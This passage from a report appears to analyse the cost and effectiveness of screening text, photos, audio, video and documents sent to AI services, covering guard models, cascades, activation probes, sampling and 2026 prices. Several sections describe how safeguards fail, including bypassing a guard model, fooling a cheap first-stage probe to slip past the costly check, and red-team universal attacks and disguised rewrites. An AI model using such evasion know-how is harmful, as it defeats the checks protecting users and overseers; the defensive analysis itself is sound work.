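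Only the two research guards accept all four of text, images, video and audio, and both need a service to convert PDFs into text or page images first. An operator who wants full coverage today would have to run a research model in production or combine several guards.

### If the one guard fails

Critics say that using one guard for all inputs creates a single point of failure. An attacker who bypasses it can use any kind of attachment, and an outage affects every input type at once. A guard like Llama Guard 4 is open to attack because it is itself a language model. According to its model card, hostile inputs could bypass it or change how it behaves.

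Guards can also share weaknesses with the models they protect. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Llama Guard 4 has the same image encoder as Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. If that encoder distorts a picture, the guard and the model get the same distorted version. Sharing an encoder also limits the risk, since a model can't act on writing that its encoder fails to pick up, but a guard with a different encoder may miss something that the main model can read.

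Advocates reply that full coverage doesn't require relying on one guard. The model's own refusals remain in place, and according to Llama Guard 4's model card, filtering both inputs and outputs gives additional security. A second check helps more if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two guards each miss 30% of harmful photos and their misses are unrelated, 9% get past both. If they miss the same photos, the second guard adds nothing, so it makes sense to choose guards with different makers and training data. However, two guards that each wrongly flag 2% of harmless photos could together flag about 4%.

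The existing text guard can stay in place, which also avoids the problem Wang and colleagues found with camera images. Meta reports that Llama Guard 4 roughly matches or beats its text-only predecessor on text, but it scored lower than that predecessor in tests by Zhu, Liu and colleagues. If the text guard stays, the service is no worse protected than one that screens only text, even when the new guard fails on pictures.

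## The case for cheap checks on everything and costly checks on a part

A guard like Llama Guard 4 needs as much computing for a holiday photo as for a photographed bomb recipe of the same size. Nearly all uploads are harmless, so most of that computing goes on pictures that a much simpler check could have cleared. People who hold the middle position want to allocate computing according to risk. They would use a cascade, in which a simple check screens every upload and passes suspicious ones to the guard, and perhaps also run the guard on a small random sample of what the simple check clears.

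A cascade misses some harm that the expensive guard would catch if it ran on everything. Supporters accept this loss because an operator who can't afford to run a large guard on every attachment may otherwise check none. The size of the loss depends on how good the cheap check is, which researchers have measured much more thoroughly for text than for photos or speech.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

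Suppose the cheap check costs c1 per item and the expensive one costs c2. The cheap check escalates a share e of all items, meaning that it passes them on to the expensive one. The average cost per item is

cost = c1 + e × c2

If the cheap check costs 1 unit per item, the expensive check costs 100, and 5.5% of items go on to the expensive check, the cascade costs an average of 6.5 units per item, compared with 100 for running the expensive check on everything.

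Nearly all of the escalated items are false alarms. If b is the base rate, and r1 and f1 are the recall and false-positive rate of the cheap check, then

e = b × r1 + (1 − b) × f1

With a base rate of 0.1% and a recall of 95%, harmful items make up less than 0.1 percentage points of the 5.5%, so nearly all the rest are false alarms. This is acceptable because a false alarm triggers one run of the expensive check and doesn't refuse anyone. The operator can therefore set the cheap check's threshold low and catch more harmful items. Doubling e to 11% would raise the cost only from 6.5 to 12.

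The cascade catches a harmful item only if both checks flag it. If the cheap check has a recall r1 of 95%, the expensive check has a recall r2 of 90%, and their misses are unrelated, the cascade's recall is r1 × r2 = 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, against 0.9 for the expensive check alone. If their misses are related, the cascade's recall can range from r1 + r2 − 1 = 0.85, when the two checks miss entirely different items, to 0.9, when the cheap check flags everything the expensive one would catch.

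In the example service, the cheap check would send 4,400 of the 80,000 daily photos to the expensive check. This cascade would catch about 68 of the 80 harmful photos at a total cost of 520,000 units. Running the expensive check on every photo would catch 72 and cost 8 million units. Spending 520,000 units on the expensive check alone would cover only 5,200 randomly chosen photos and catch about five harmful ones.

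An operator may be able to tolerate four extra misses a day for insults but not for weapons instructions. The operator can set a separate threshold for each category, and the cost formula gives the cost of lowering the threshold for the most serious one.

### Anthropic's cascades

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested cascades on prompts that asked for help with biological weapons. They trained the checks on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The test set included kinds of disguise that were not in the training data, and prompts from people Anthropic had recruited to break an earlier system. The expensive check was a classifier as large as the model it protected.

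With a good cheap first stage, the cost fell more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy, though the costs are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential. At some settings the cascade did slightly better than the large classifier alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think this is because the first stage and the large classifier made different mistakes, so the first stage cleared many harmless prompts that the large classifier would have wrongly flagged.

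However, nobody had attacked these cascades directly. The red-teamers had tested other classifiers, and the researchers warn that an attacker who gets the weak first stage to confidently classify a prompt as harmless bypasses the strong one.

Anthropic's later work on protecting Claude from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse includes some of that missing test. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues wanted to reduce the extra computing their exchange classifier needed, so they built a cascade. A classifier about a third the size of the second stage checked every exchange and escalated roughly 10%. Such a cascade needs 1/3 + 0.1, or about 43%, of the computing that the second stage would need to check all traffic. The first stage accounts for 77% of the cascade's computing, so the savings are limited unless it is much smaller than the second. The whole system reduced computing 5.4-fold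 compared with the exchange classifier, but updating the second-stage classifier had already reduced it threefold.

For the final system, Anthropic replaced the small classifier with an activation probe. The probe scores every exchange while Claude writes and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The final score for an escalated exchange combines both raw scores:

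z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

| System | Computing, with the older system at 100 | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier on everything | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one on about 10% | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together on about 5.5% | 3.5 | 0.050% |

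The paper reports a fortyfold saving in computing compared with the exchange classifier. Compared with the original 2025 system, which used less computing than that classifier, the saving is about 29-fold. In Anthropic's tests for the new paper, the final system refused 0.05% of requests and the original system refused 0.073%. The paper also gives a rate of 0.38% for the original system, but that figure comes from an earlier study. For a service with a million requests a day, 0.05% would be 500 refusals and 0.38% would be 3,800. The final system refused slightly more than either of the two systems immediately before it, so the probe's advantage is that it uses less computing.

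Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system, and their one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. No attack drew detailed answers to all eight test questions. One vulnerability is too few to rank the final system firmly against the older one, because red-teamers would have found one or none about 12% of the time even if the two had been equally easy to break. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal attacks on the middle cascade with substantial effort and automated tools, although the paid participants had found none.

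These refusal rates probably won't apply to a general photo screen, because ordinary photos resemble violent or sexual ones far more often than ordinary requests resemble questions about nerve agents.

### How a probe works

An activation probe is cheap because it reuses numbers that the model has to compute anyway in order to answer. In its simplest form it computes a weighted sum for each token:

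p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of internal numbers for the token, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts w and b using labelled examples and leaves the main model unchanged.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues illustrate the difference in computation with Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. A probe that uses every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate guard the size of the 4-billion-parameter version needs about 8 billion. For a picture of 1,024 tokens, the probe needs about 0.4 billion operations and the guard about 8 trillion, plus those needed to encode the picture. Using a separate language model as a moderator can double the cost of serving an answer, according to *Hidden-State Probes as a Practical Recipe for Streaming Moderation of LLM Outputs*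 (2026).

Training a probe to work while the model writes is harder than the formula suggests. The label covers the whole exchange, but a harmful answer and a harmless one can begin with the same sentence. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 on that shared opening, which is in fact harmless. Anthropic's solution was to give each token's error the weight

weight_t = exp(z_t / τ) / (sum of exp(z / τ) over all tokens)

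where z_t is the probe's raw score at token t, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and τ is a setting that Anthropic fixed at 1. A token with a score of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The harmless opening of a harmful answer hardly affects training, while a confident false alarm in a harmless answer costs the probe heavily.

On about 7,000 recorded red-teaming exchanges, the best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching the Haiku classifier, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked well because the probe's errors overlapped less with the Haiku classifier's than another classifier's did. Anthropic chose the weights for each combination using the same data on which it reported the results, so the reported gain is somewhat overstated.

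### Long inputs

Google has put probes into production for Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the Google DeepMind research behind them, which focused on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers found that a probe can fail badly when the harmful part of an input is surrounded by a lot of harmless material.

The simplest way for a probe to score a long input is to average the scores of all its tokens. Suppose a document has 10,000 tokens, of which 50 consecutive tokens are harmful and score 10, while the rest score −1. The average is about −0.95, so the document passes. If the probe instead takes the highest average over any ten tokens in a row, the document scores 10. In Google DeepMind's tests on prompts padded with large amounts of code, the averaging probe missed 99% of attacks. The probe the researchers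 selected, which takes the highest score over short windows, missed 3%.

Scanning for the worst passage can raise more false alarms on longer inputs, because they contain more passages that could trigger one. One design that relied on the highest-scoring tokens wrongly flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The moving-average probe, a type that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had recommended as a very cheap first stage, flagged 13.6%, and the selected probe flagged 1.2%. If a probe costs 1 unit per item and the expensive check costs 100, a cascade on long inputs would cost 14.6 units per item with the moving-average probe and 2.2 with the selected probe.

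Kramár and colleagues trained all but one of their probes on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. Documents and videos also add many tokens, so an operator should test a probe on attachments as long as those its users send.

A cascade can also use the probe alone to clear or flag easy cases. Google DeepMind's version clears a prompt if the probe's score is below one threshold, flags it if the score is above a second, and sends it to a large model only if the score falls in between. A probe that passed 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer weighted errors than either did alone. One such pairing beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, although the error bars overlap widely.

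The researchers weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are very rare. An operator who cared more about missed attacks would choose different thresholds and might rank the systems differently.

### Do probes work on photos and speech?

The best direct evidence comes from Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), whose system is also called *OMNIGUARD* but is unrelated to the guard by Zhu, Wen and colleagues. They first looked for a layer where the model represents a picture and its caption in much the same way. For each layer they computed

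U = (average similarity of matching pairs) − (average similarity of mismatched pairs)

and chose the layer with the highest U. For Molmo-7B, an open model that accepts images, it was layer 22 of 28. They did the same with recordings and transcripts for LLaMA-Omni 8B, an open speech model, and got layer 21 of 32. A small network then read the numbers at that layer and classified the request.

The image version of the probe caught an average of 95% of harmful requests across six test sets that pair a picture with a question, compared with 47% for Llama Guard 3 Vision. On VLSBench, where the question looks innocent without the picture, the probe caught about 92% and Llama Guard 3 Vision about 4%. The audio version scored between 82% and 99% on nine test sets, most of them made by converting written requests into synthetic speech. On a text benchmark, the same method took 0.04 seconds, while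 the fastest separate guard took 4.85 seconds.

These results are less conclusive than they look. The image scores measure only how many harmful requests the probe caught, so a check that flagged every photo would score 100%. Without a false-positive rate for ordinary photos, an operator can't estimate e, and so can't work out what a cascade would cost or how many users it would wrongly block. False positives are a real worry because the training data had 3,024 harmful pairs and only 517 harmless ones. All the harmless pairs came from one collection that contributed no harmful ones, so the network may partly have learned to tell collections apart. The network also averages over all the tokens in a request, a method that failed on long inputs in Google DeepMind's tests.

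A probe trained on typed requests may not work on pictures. *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* (2025) compared the internal states of Llama 3.2 Vision, an open Meta model, for harmless and harmful requests. The states clearly diverged in layers 9 to 20 when the requests were text, but there was no significant divergence in those layers with harmful pictures. Verma and colleagues' results don't contradict this, because they trained their image probe on image requests and their audio probe on speech. An operator should plan to train probes on each input type that the service accepts.

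Two more studies support reading a vision model's internal states. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) found that harmless and malicious inputs separate more cleanly in the middle layers than in surface-level representations, and that simple statistical tests on those layers can flag an input before the model answers. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared detectors on three vision models and five kinds of attack. Two earlier detectors that used internal states generally did better on average than three that didn't, but their worst result on any one attack was not always better. Both studies concern jailbreaks, so the results may not apply to harmful questions that users ask plainly.

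Developers who rent a model can't install a probe, so they need a different cheap first stage, such as a small image classifier, and have to pay to run it on every photo.

### What the cheap check lets through

Probes often do well on the data they were built for. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) attached probes with 12.6 million parameters, under 0.2% of the main model's size, to an open 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The probes reached an F1 of 99 on one text benchmark but only 83 and 84 on two others. *False Sense of Security* (2025) argues that detectors of this kind fail to generalise.

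A threshold that suits one dataset may not suit another, according to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026). On an independent set of prompts, its probes flagged between 29% and 42% of harmless requests that merely sounded harmful. In a cascade, such errors mostly raise the cost of checking. If nearly all requests to a security training product were of this kind, e would be around 35%, and the average cost per item would be 36 instead of 6.5.

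Missed harm is the more serious problem because the second stage never checks what the first one clears. When Google DeepMind had a model rewrite attack requests to disguise them, the selected probe missed 42% and Gemini 2.5 Flash alone missed 21%. A cascade recovers only some of the difference, because the probe refers only its uncertain cases to Flash. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

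Most people who send harmful photos don't try to evade detection, so a cheap check tuned on the service's own traffic may catch nearly as many of their photos as an expensive one. Against a determined attacker, the cheap check's recall could be much lower than any benchmark suggests, so categories with a few very dangerous users need a lower threshold for that check, or a stronger check on everything.

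### Checking a sample of requests

An operator can also run the expensive check on a random share of requests and use the results to find accounts that repeatedly misuse the service. If the operator samples a share s of requests and the check has a recall of r, the chance of catching a user at least once in n harmful requests is

1 − (1 − s × r)^n

With s = 2% and r = 0.8, a single harmful request has a 1.6% chance of being caught. The chance of catching at least one is about 15% after ten harmful requests, 55% after fifty and 90% after 143. Sampling 2% of requests costs 2 units per request at the prices used above, less than a third of the cascade's 6.5.

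For that price the operator can detect persistent misuse but prevent almost no misuse. On average the service would answer about 60 harmful requests before the check first caught the user. Someone who asks one dangerous question and leaves will almost certainly get an answer, as will someone who spreads fifty questions across fifty accounts that the operator can't link.

The formula also assumes that the check has an independent 80% chance of catching each request it screens. But the check may miss every request from a user who always sends the same kind of picture. If it catches everything it screens from 80% of such users and nothing from the other 20%, the chance of catching a user within 143 requests is about 76% instead of 90%, and it never exceeds 80% however many requests the user sends.

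Harmless users also become more likely to be flagged as they send more requests. With a false-positive rate of 1% and independent errors, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests has a more than 99.99% chance of at least one wrong flag. Suspending accounts after a single flag would therefore punish many of the service's most frequent users.

Random sampling is useful alongside a cascade because it is one of the few ways to find harm that the first stage clears. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* describe a related choice, in which customers can send human reviewers images with confidence scores below a threshold, or a random percentage of images. The threshold selects uncertain cases, so only the random sample can include mistakes that the software made confidently.

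However, the audit is slow when harm is rare. In the example service, the cheap check would clear about 75,600 photos a day, four of them harmful. A 2% sample of the cleared photos would include a harmful one about every twelve days, and the expensive check would miss some of those. An operator who wants to know the first stage's recall sooner would have to test it on photos already known to be harmful, which may not resemble what users send.

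Random sampling doesn't suit CSAM, where a single file matters and hash matching takes little enough computing to run on every upload.

### Checking part of a file

A minute of video at 30 frames per second contains 1,800 frames, and consecutive frames are nearly identical, so services check only some of them. If a harmful scene lasts d seconds and the service checks one frame every T seconds, the chance that it checks at least one frame from the scene is d/T, up to a maximum of 100%. A service that checks one frame every 10 seconds will catch a 3-second scene 30% of the time, even if it judges every frame correctly.

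Published sampling rates are much higher than that. Stream, which sells moderation tools, gives a default of one frame per second in its *Video Moderation* documentation, with a lower rate for long videos. AWS uses two frames per second as its example for customers who sample frames themselves. At one frame per second, a 3-second scene yields three frames.

The models that answer questions about videos often sample frames far more sparsely. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 32 frames is typical for an hour-long video, or one frame every 112 seconds. A 3-second scene would have less than a 3% chance of appearing in any of those frames. When the number of frames is fixed, the chance of missing a harmful segment grows with the length of the video.

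Because the model receives so few frames, the service can check only those frames if the check is only meant to stop the model from acting on harmful content. An hour of video then needs 32 image checks. This is not enough if the service also stores or shares the video, because other people can watch the frames that the model skipped.

Checking more frames also raises the chance of a false alarm. Stream gives a video the strictest verdict given to any of its frames. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% per frame, a harmless one-minute video checked at one frame per second would have about a 6% chance of being wrongly flagged. At 1% per frame, the chance would be 45%. These figures assume the frames are independent, but similar frames tend to get the same verdict, so the real rates would be lower. A threshold that works for single photos may still be too strict for videos.

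*The Temporal Moderation Gap* (2026) studied clips produced by video generators and found that checking all 97 frames of a clip separately caught harm that sparse sampling missed, but still missed harm that lies in the movement. People agreed with the study's automatic judge on 87% of the clips it called harmful when the frames ran in order. With the frames shuffled, people called only 11% of the clips harmful. For such harm, money spent on checking more frames would be better spent on a guard that processes a short sequence together. The study rebuilt typical filters from open-source parts and didn't test any live service, so it is uncertain how much of this harm commercial products miss.

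Audio works differently because a check needs a stretch of sound rather than an instant. Suppose a service checks a 10-second window out of every 30 seconds, and a speaker makes a 5-second threat at a random moment. A window overlaps some part of the threat (10 + 5)/30 = 50% of the time, but contains all of it only (10 − 5)/30, or about 17%, of the time. A fragment may not be enough to recognise the threat, so checking a third of the recording can catch much less than a third of short threats. The money may be better spent on transcribing everything, running a cheap text check on the transcript and using the audio guard only for recordings with shouting, other voices or long passages without words.

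For documents, the chance of catching harmful content depends on how many pages are harmful. If a service checks 5 random pages of a 20-page document, it has a 25% chance of finding a single harmful page. The chance of finding at least one rises to 60% with three harmful pages and 81% with five. Checking 5 pages per document would cut the example service's daily page checks from 200,000 to 50,000. It would almost always catch a 12-page weapons manual inside a 20-page file, but would usually miss one page of instructions inserted into a textbook.

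Checking a random sample of pages is a poor choice when the service can tell pages apart with little compute. It can extract the stored text from every page, run a text check on all of it, and send the image guard only the pages with large pictures or little stored text. A scanned document would still need an image check on every page, while a typed contract might need none.

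## What it costs to screen an image, a minute of audio or a page

An operator needs to limit checks on attachments only if checking them all costs too much. At 2026 list prices, checking the example service's 80,000 daily photos costs $60 a day with either Amazon's or Microsoft's filter, and OpenAI's is free. Recordings and document pages cost more to check, and the staff who handle flagged items can cost even more.

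### How many tokens an attachment makes

A guard model's computing grows with the number of tokens it processes, so a large photo takes more than a small one. For an image encoder that uses 14-pixel squares and merges every four neighbours into one token, the count is

tokens = (width / 14) × (height / 14) / 4

A photo of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens, and doubling its width and height quadruples that number. Many services shrink large photos first, which limits the cost but can make small text unreadable.

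Document pages need a higher resolution because the print is small. A page rendered at 1,344 by 1,904 pixels makes 3,264 tokens, while the text alone of a 400-word page is about 2,400 characters, or 600 tokens. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* price page gives an estimate close to the image figure, 2,900 input tokens for documents in which 30% of pages have tables and 30% have figures. The wording implies that this covers 1,000 pages, but it only makes sense for one.

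An audio encoder that made one token from every 80 milliseconds of sound would produce 750 tokens a minute. A 150-word transcript of the same minute is about 225 tokens, but transcription costs extra. The token rate varies between encoders, so Caylent's *Amazon Bedrock Pricing Explained*, a guide from a consultancy that works with AWS, advises developers to use the token count the model reports instead of converting minutes by a general rule.

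The table applies these counts to the example service. It assumes a typed prompt of 200 characters and an answer of 1,500 characters, the lengths in AWS's pricing example.

| Content | Tokens each | Items a day | Tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed prompt | 50 | 1,000,000 | 50 million |
| Answer | 375 | 1,000,000 | 375 million |
| Photo | 1,024 | 80,000 | 82 million |
| Minute of audio | 750 | 20,000 | 15 million |
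| 20-page document, as images | 65,280 | 10,000 | 653 million |
| 20-page document, as text | 12,000 | 10,000 | 120 million |

Only 1% of requests include documents, but when processed as images, those documents account for 87% of all attachment tokens. That is more tokens than all typed prompts and answers combined.

### Guard size, written reasoning and idle machines

A guard's cost per token depends on its size, and prices for Google's Gemma 3 models give an idea of how much. In August 2026 AWS charged $0.04 per million input tokens for the version with 4 billion parameters, $0.09 for 12 billion and $0.23 for 27 billion. By that measure, a guard with 12 billion parameters, like Llama Guard 4, costs a little over twice as much per token as one with 4 billion.

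Guards that write out their reasoning cost more than guards that return one word, because providers charge more for the tokens a model writes than for the tokens it reads. AWS charged $0.07 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens for the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss-safeguard models. At those prices, the input for a million checks of 350 tokens each would cost $24.50. Writing 500 tokens of reasoning per check would add $100, while returning a single word would add 20 cents.

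An operator who runs a guard on rented machines also pays for idle capacity. If traffic in the busiest hour is three times the daily average, and the operator rents enough capacity for that hour all day, two-thirds of the capacity is idle on average and each check costs three times as much as on a fully used machine.

Adding and removing machines as traffic changes reduces this waste, but it doesn't help services with few attachments. Developers can import their own model into Bedrock and pay by the minute while it is active. In August 2026 AWS gave the example of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which takes two units at $0.05718 a minute each. AWS bills in five-minute windows, so checking a single photo in a quiet hour would cost 57 cents, about 760 times the price of Bedrock's ready-made image filter. Running one copy all day would cost $165. That would be cheaper than the filter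 only above about 220,000 images a day, and the example service has 80,000 photos.

### List prices in 2026

Amazon and Microsoft both charge a flat fee per image and bill text in units of up to 1,000 characters, so a text of 1,001 characters counts as two units. Microsoft's *Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane*, the price page for the service formerly called Azure AI Content Safety, lists a free allowance of 5,000 text records and 5,000 images a month. The table's dollar rates for Azure come from Turbo360's *AI Content Safety*, part of a guide to managing Azure costs.

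Llama Guard 4 has no single price, because anyone can host it. The hosting company DeepInfra charged $0.18 per million tokens. The table converts that price into the same units, without counting the tokens in the guard's own instructions.

| Service | 1,000 text units | 1,000 images | Date of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, Bedrock Guardrails | $0.15 | $0.75 | August 2026 |
| Microsoft, Azure AI Content Safety | $0.38 | $0.75 | August 2026 |
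| OpenAI, moderation endpoint | Free | Free | Autumn 2026 |
| Llama Guard 4 on DeepInfra | About $0.05 | About $0.18 | May 2026 |

OpenAI says its endpoint is free within rate limits, so an operator with a million requests a day would have to check whether those limits are high enough.

Prices have fallen a good deal since these services started. Microsoft charged $1.50 per 1,000 images and $0.75 per 1,000 text records when it launched its filter in May 2023 (Zarfati, 2023, *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety*), and both prices have since halved. Amazon cut its price for text filtering by 80% in December 2024 (AWS, 2024, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%*), so the previous price was $0.75 per 1,000 units. An operator who decided in 2023 that screening was too expensive may be relying on outdated prices.

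Location and interface also affect the price. In July 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* page for its separate European Sovereign Cloud listed text filtering at about €0.26 per 1,000 units, with no price for images. Bedrock's newer text-only interface charged $0.07 per 1,000 text units to screen for harmful content in August 2026, less than half the usual rate, so text-only screening at Amazon is cheaper than the table shows.

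### The example service's daily bill

Each request in the example service has a 200-character prompt, which is one text unit, and a 1,500-character answer, which is two. A million requests therefore make 3 million units. At Amazon's August 2026 prices the calculation for each input type is:

| Input | Calculation | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| Typed prompts and answers | 3,000,000 × $0.00015 | $450 |
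| Photos | 80,000 × $0.00075 | $60 |
| Audio: transcription | 20,000 × $0.006 | $120 |
| Audio: text check on the transcript | 20,000 × $0.00015 | $3 |
| Document pages, as images | 200,000 × $0.00075 | $150 |

Text-only screening costs $450 a day. Adding photos and audio raises the cost to $633, and adding pages raises it to $783. The 200,000 pages cost two and a half times as much to screen as the 80,000 photos, and they account for 45% of the $333 that full coverage adds.

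The same calculation for the other two paid services appears below, using Amazon's transcription price throughout. For Llama Guard 4, it assumes that the guard's instructions take 300 tokens per check and that the service checks the prompt first, then the prompt with the answer. It also assumes that the service sends each photo once and each page separately.

| Coverage | AWS | Azure | Llama Guard 4 on DeepInfra |
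|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | $450 | $1,140 | $194 |
| Everything except document pages | $633 | $1,328 | $329 |
| Everything | $783 | $1,478 | $457 |

Full coverage costs 30% more than text-only screening on Azure, where screening text is expensive, and 74% more on Amazon. On DeepInfra it more than doubles the bill because screening text is cheap there, but the total is the lowest of the three.

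Transcribing the example service's audio costs $120 a day, and checking the transcripts costs $3. A voice product that already transcribes audio in order to answer would pay only the extra $3. Other services can also transcribe more cheaply. In August 2026 AWS listed Voxtral Mini, a small Mistral model that turns speech into text, at $0.04 per million tokens. Assuming 750 tokens of sound and 225 of transcript a minute, it would transcribe the 20,000 recordings for less than a dollar a day. Those token counts would have to be more than 100 times too low before Amazon's $0.006 a minute was cheaper.

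#### Pages that need text recognition

The $150 for document pages doesn't pay for a full check of their text, because the image filter has a 100-word limit. An operator who wants to check all the text has to extract it first.

If a file has stored text, ordinary software can extract it at almost no cost. Checking the text of all 200,000 pages a day then costs $90, at three text units a page. Scans need text recognition, which Microsoft charges for separately, per 1,000 pages, according to its *Pricing for Azure Content Understanding in Foundry Tools*. Amazon's service for turning documents into structured data cost $0.010 a page in August 2026, or $2,000 a day for 200,000 pages.

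Using that service on every page raises the full bill from $783 to $2,723, and documents account for 77% of it. This is close to a worst case, because Amazon's service does more than recognise text and few operators receive only scans. If one document in ten were a scan, text recognition would cost $200 a day. A guard that accepts images can also screen the page directly, as in the estimate for Llama Guard 4, where screening all the pages cost $128.

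#### Video

The example service takes no video, but if it did, video would soon become its largest screening expense. At one frame per second, a one-minute clip needs 60 image checks, which cost 4.5 cents at Amazon's price. If 10,000 requests a day included such a clip, screening the frames would cost $450 a day, as much as screening all the typed text.

### Compared with the model's own bill

These sums are hard to judge without knowing what the operator pays for answers. Suppose each request gives the main model 300 input tokens, including the operator's standing instructions, and the model writes 375 tokens. If the model takes the pages as images, the attachments add 750 million input tokens a day, bringing the daily total to about 1,050 million input tokens and 375 million output tokens.

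According to Caylent, which checked the prices on 21 July 2026, Amazon charged $2.75 per million input tokens and $16.50 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-priced OpenAI model. The model would cost

1,050 × $2.75 + 375 × $16.50 = about $9,070 a day

GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model in the same family, would cost about $3,630. Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, at $0.04 and $0.08, would cost about $72.

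| Coverage, at AWS prices | Against Terra | Against Luna | Against Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, $450 | 5% | 12% | 6 times |
| Everything except document pages, $633 | 7% | 17% | 9 times |
| Everything, $783 | 9% | 22% | 11 times |

For a service that runs on Terra, screening everything instead of only text raises the combined bill for answers and screening by about 3.5%. Adding only photos raises it by 0.6%. Terra's fee for taking in one page as an image is nearly a cent, about 12 times Amazon's fee for screening it, so an operator who can afford to let users upload documents can usually afford to screen them.

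Screening costs even less relative to a model that reasons before it answers, because providers charge for the hidden reasoning as output. With 1,000 tokens of reasoning per answer, Terra would cost about $25,600 a day, and full screening would cost about 3% of that.

The comparison with Gemma is the least favorable to full screening. At Amazon's prices, the checks would cost far more than running the model, and Llama Guard 4 wouldn't solve this because it is three times as large as this Gemma model. But screening the typed text alone costs six times as much as running the model, and an operator who pays that seems to have little reason to refuse another $60 to screen photos. An operator unwilling to pay for either could use OpenAI's free endpoint or a much smaller guard, and a cascade or a probe would reduce the computing further.

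Other estimates of the share spent on guards are in the same range. In Caylent's worked example, two text safeguards cost $225 a month, or 9% of the $2,475 spent on the chat assistant's model. The content filter alone costs $135, or about 5%. *The Guardrail Tax*, a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, says a well-designed set of guards costs less than a couple of percent of spending on the main model, but it gives no source for the figure.

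An agent may take dozens of steps for one request, according to Jinno (2026), in *[Update] InvokeGuardrailChecks API has been added to Amazon Bedrock!*, so it needs more checks. If an agent receives a screenshot at each of 30 steps, screening them all costs 2.25 cents. Processing them with Terra would cost about $1.31, because the model takes in all the earlier screenshots again at every step, or about 23 cents if the provider's discount for repeated input applied every time. Screening is a small part of the total either way.

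Blocking a request early also saves a little money. If an input filter blocks a prompt, the operator pays for the check but not for the model's answer, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. A check with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would block 871 of the example service's photos a day and save about $9 on Terra. Most of that saving would come from refusing harmless users, so it shouldn't count as a benefit.

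### Reviewers, labels and upkeep

Human review can cost more than the filter. If a reviewer paid $20 an hour takes 30 seconds to judge each flagged photo, the 871 flags take a little over seven hours and cost $145 a day, more than twice the $60 for the filter. The wage and the time are assumptions, but at that wage the reviewer would have to work more than twice as fast for the filter to cost more.

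The cost of reviewing flagged images depends largely on the false-positive rate. On Meta's own test set, Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 9% of harmless answers to prompts with a single image. At that rate, it would flag about 7,200 of the example service's harmless photos a day, and reviewing them would cost $1,200 a day. Ordinary traffic is probably easier to classify than a safety test set, so the real rate may be much lower. An operator should still measure the rate on its own traffic before promising that a person will review every flag.

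False flags are a problem for text too. The same guard wrongly flagged 11% of harmless answers in English. Even at a 1% rate, the million typed prompts would produce 10,000 flags, which would cost about $1,670 a day to review. An operator who can't afford reviewers for photos probably can't afford them for text either, and relies on the software's flags without human review.

The software's mistakes also lead to appeals. If one in ten of the 799 people with wrongly blocked photos complained, and each complaint took five minutes, the operator would spend about $133 a day on them. *The Guardrail Tax* argues that the larger loss comes from people who leave without complaining. That may well be right, but the post offers no data. To check, an operator would have to compare the return rates of blocked and unblocked users.

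Labelled data is mostly a one-off cost, but each input type needs its own. Developers who train a guard need the most labelled data. OpenAI found that adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples to the training data of an earlier moderation model raised its average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect. Buying a filter avoids most of this work, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters* (2025) advertised that benefit, along with not having to moderate images by hand.

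Even operators that buy a filter need labelled examples to choose a threshold, and harmful ones are hard to find. If 0.1% of photos are harmful, collecting 300 harmful ones by labelling random photos would mean going through about 300,000. At 30 seconds each and $20 an hour, that would cost $50,000, more than two years of filter fees for the photos. Operators can look through flagged photos and user reports instead, which is much cheaper but misses harmful photos that were neither flagged nor reported.

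Screening also takes recurring work because providers update their models. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation endpoint and warns that rules built on its scores may need recalibration. AWS automatically updates the models behind its guardrails and recommends that customers keep testing them. A service that screens text, photos, audio and pages has four sets of tests to rerun after each change and more parts that can fail.

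If maintaining one extra input type takes a tenth of the time of an engineer who costs $200,000 a year, it costs $55 a day, about the same as the filter fee for the example service's photos. The engineering cost hardly falls with traffic, so a service with a hundredth of the traffic would pay 60 cents a day to filter its photos but still need most of that engineering time.

### Who can blame the cost

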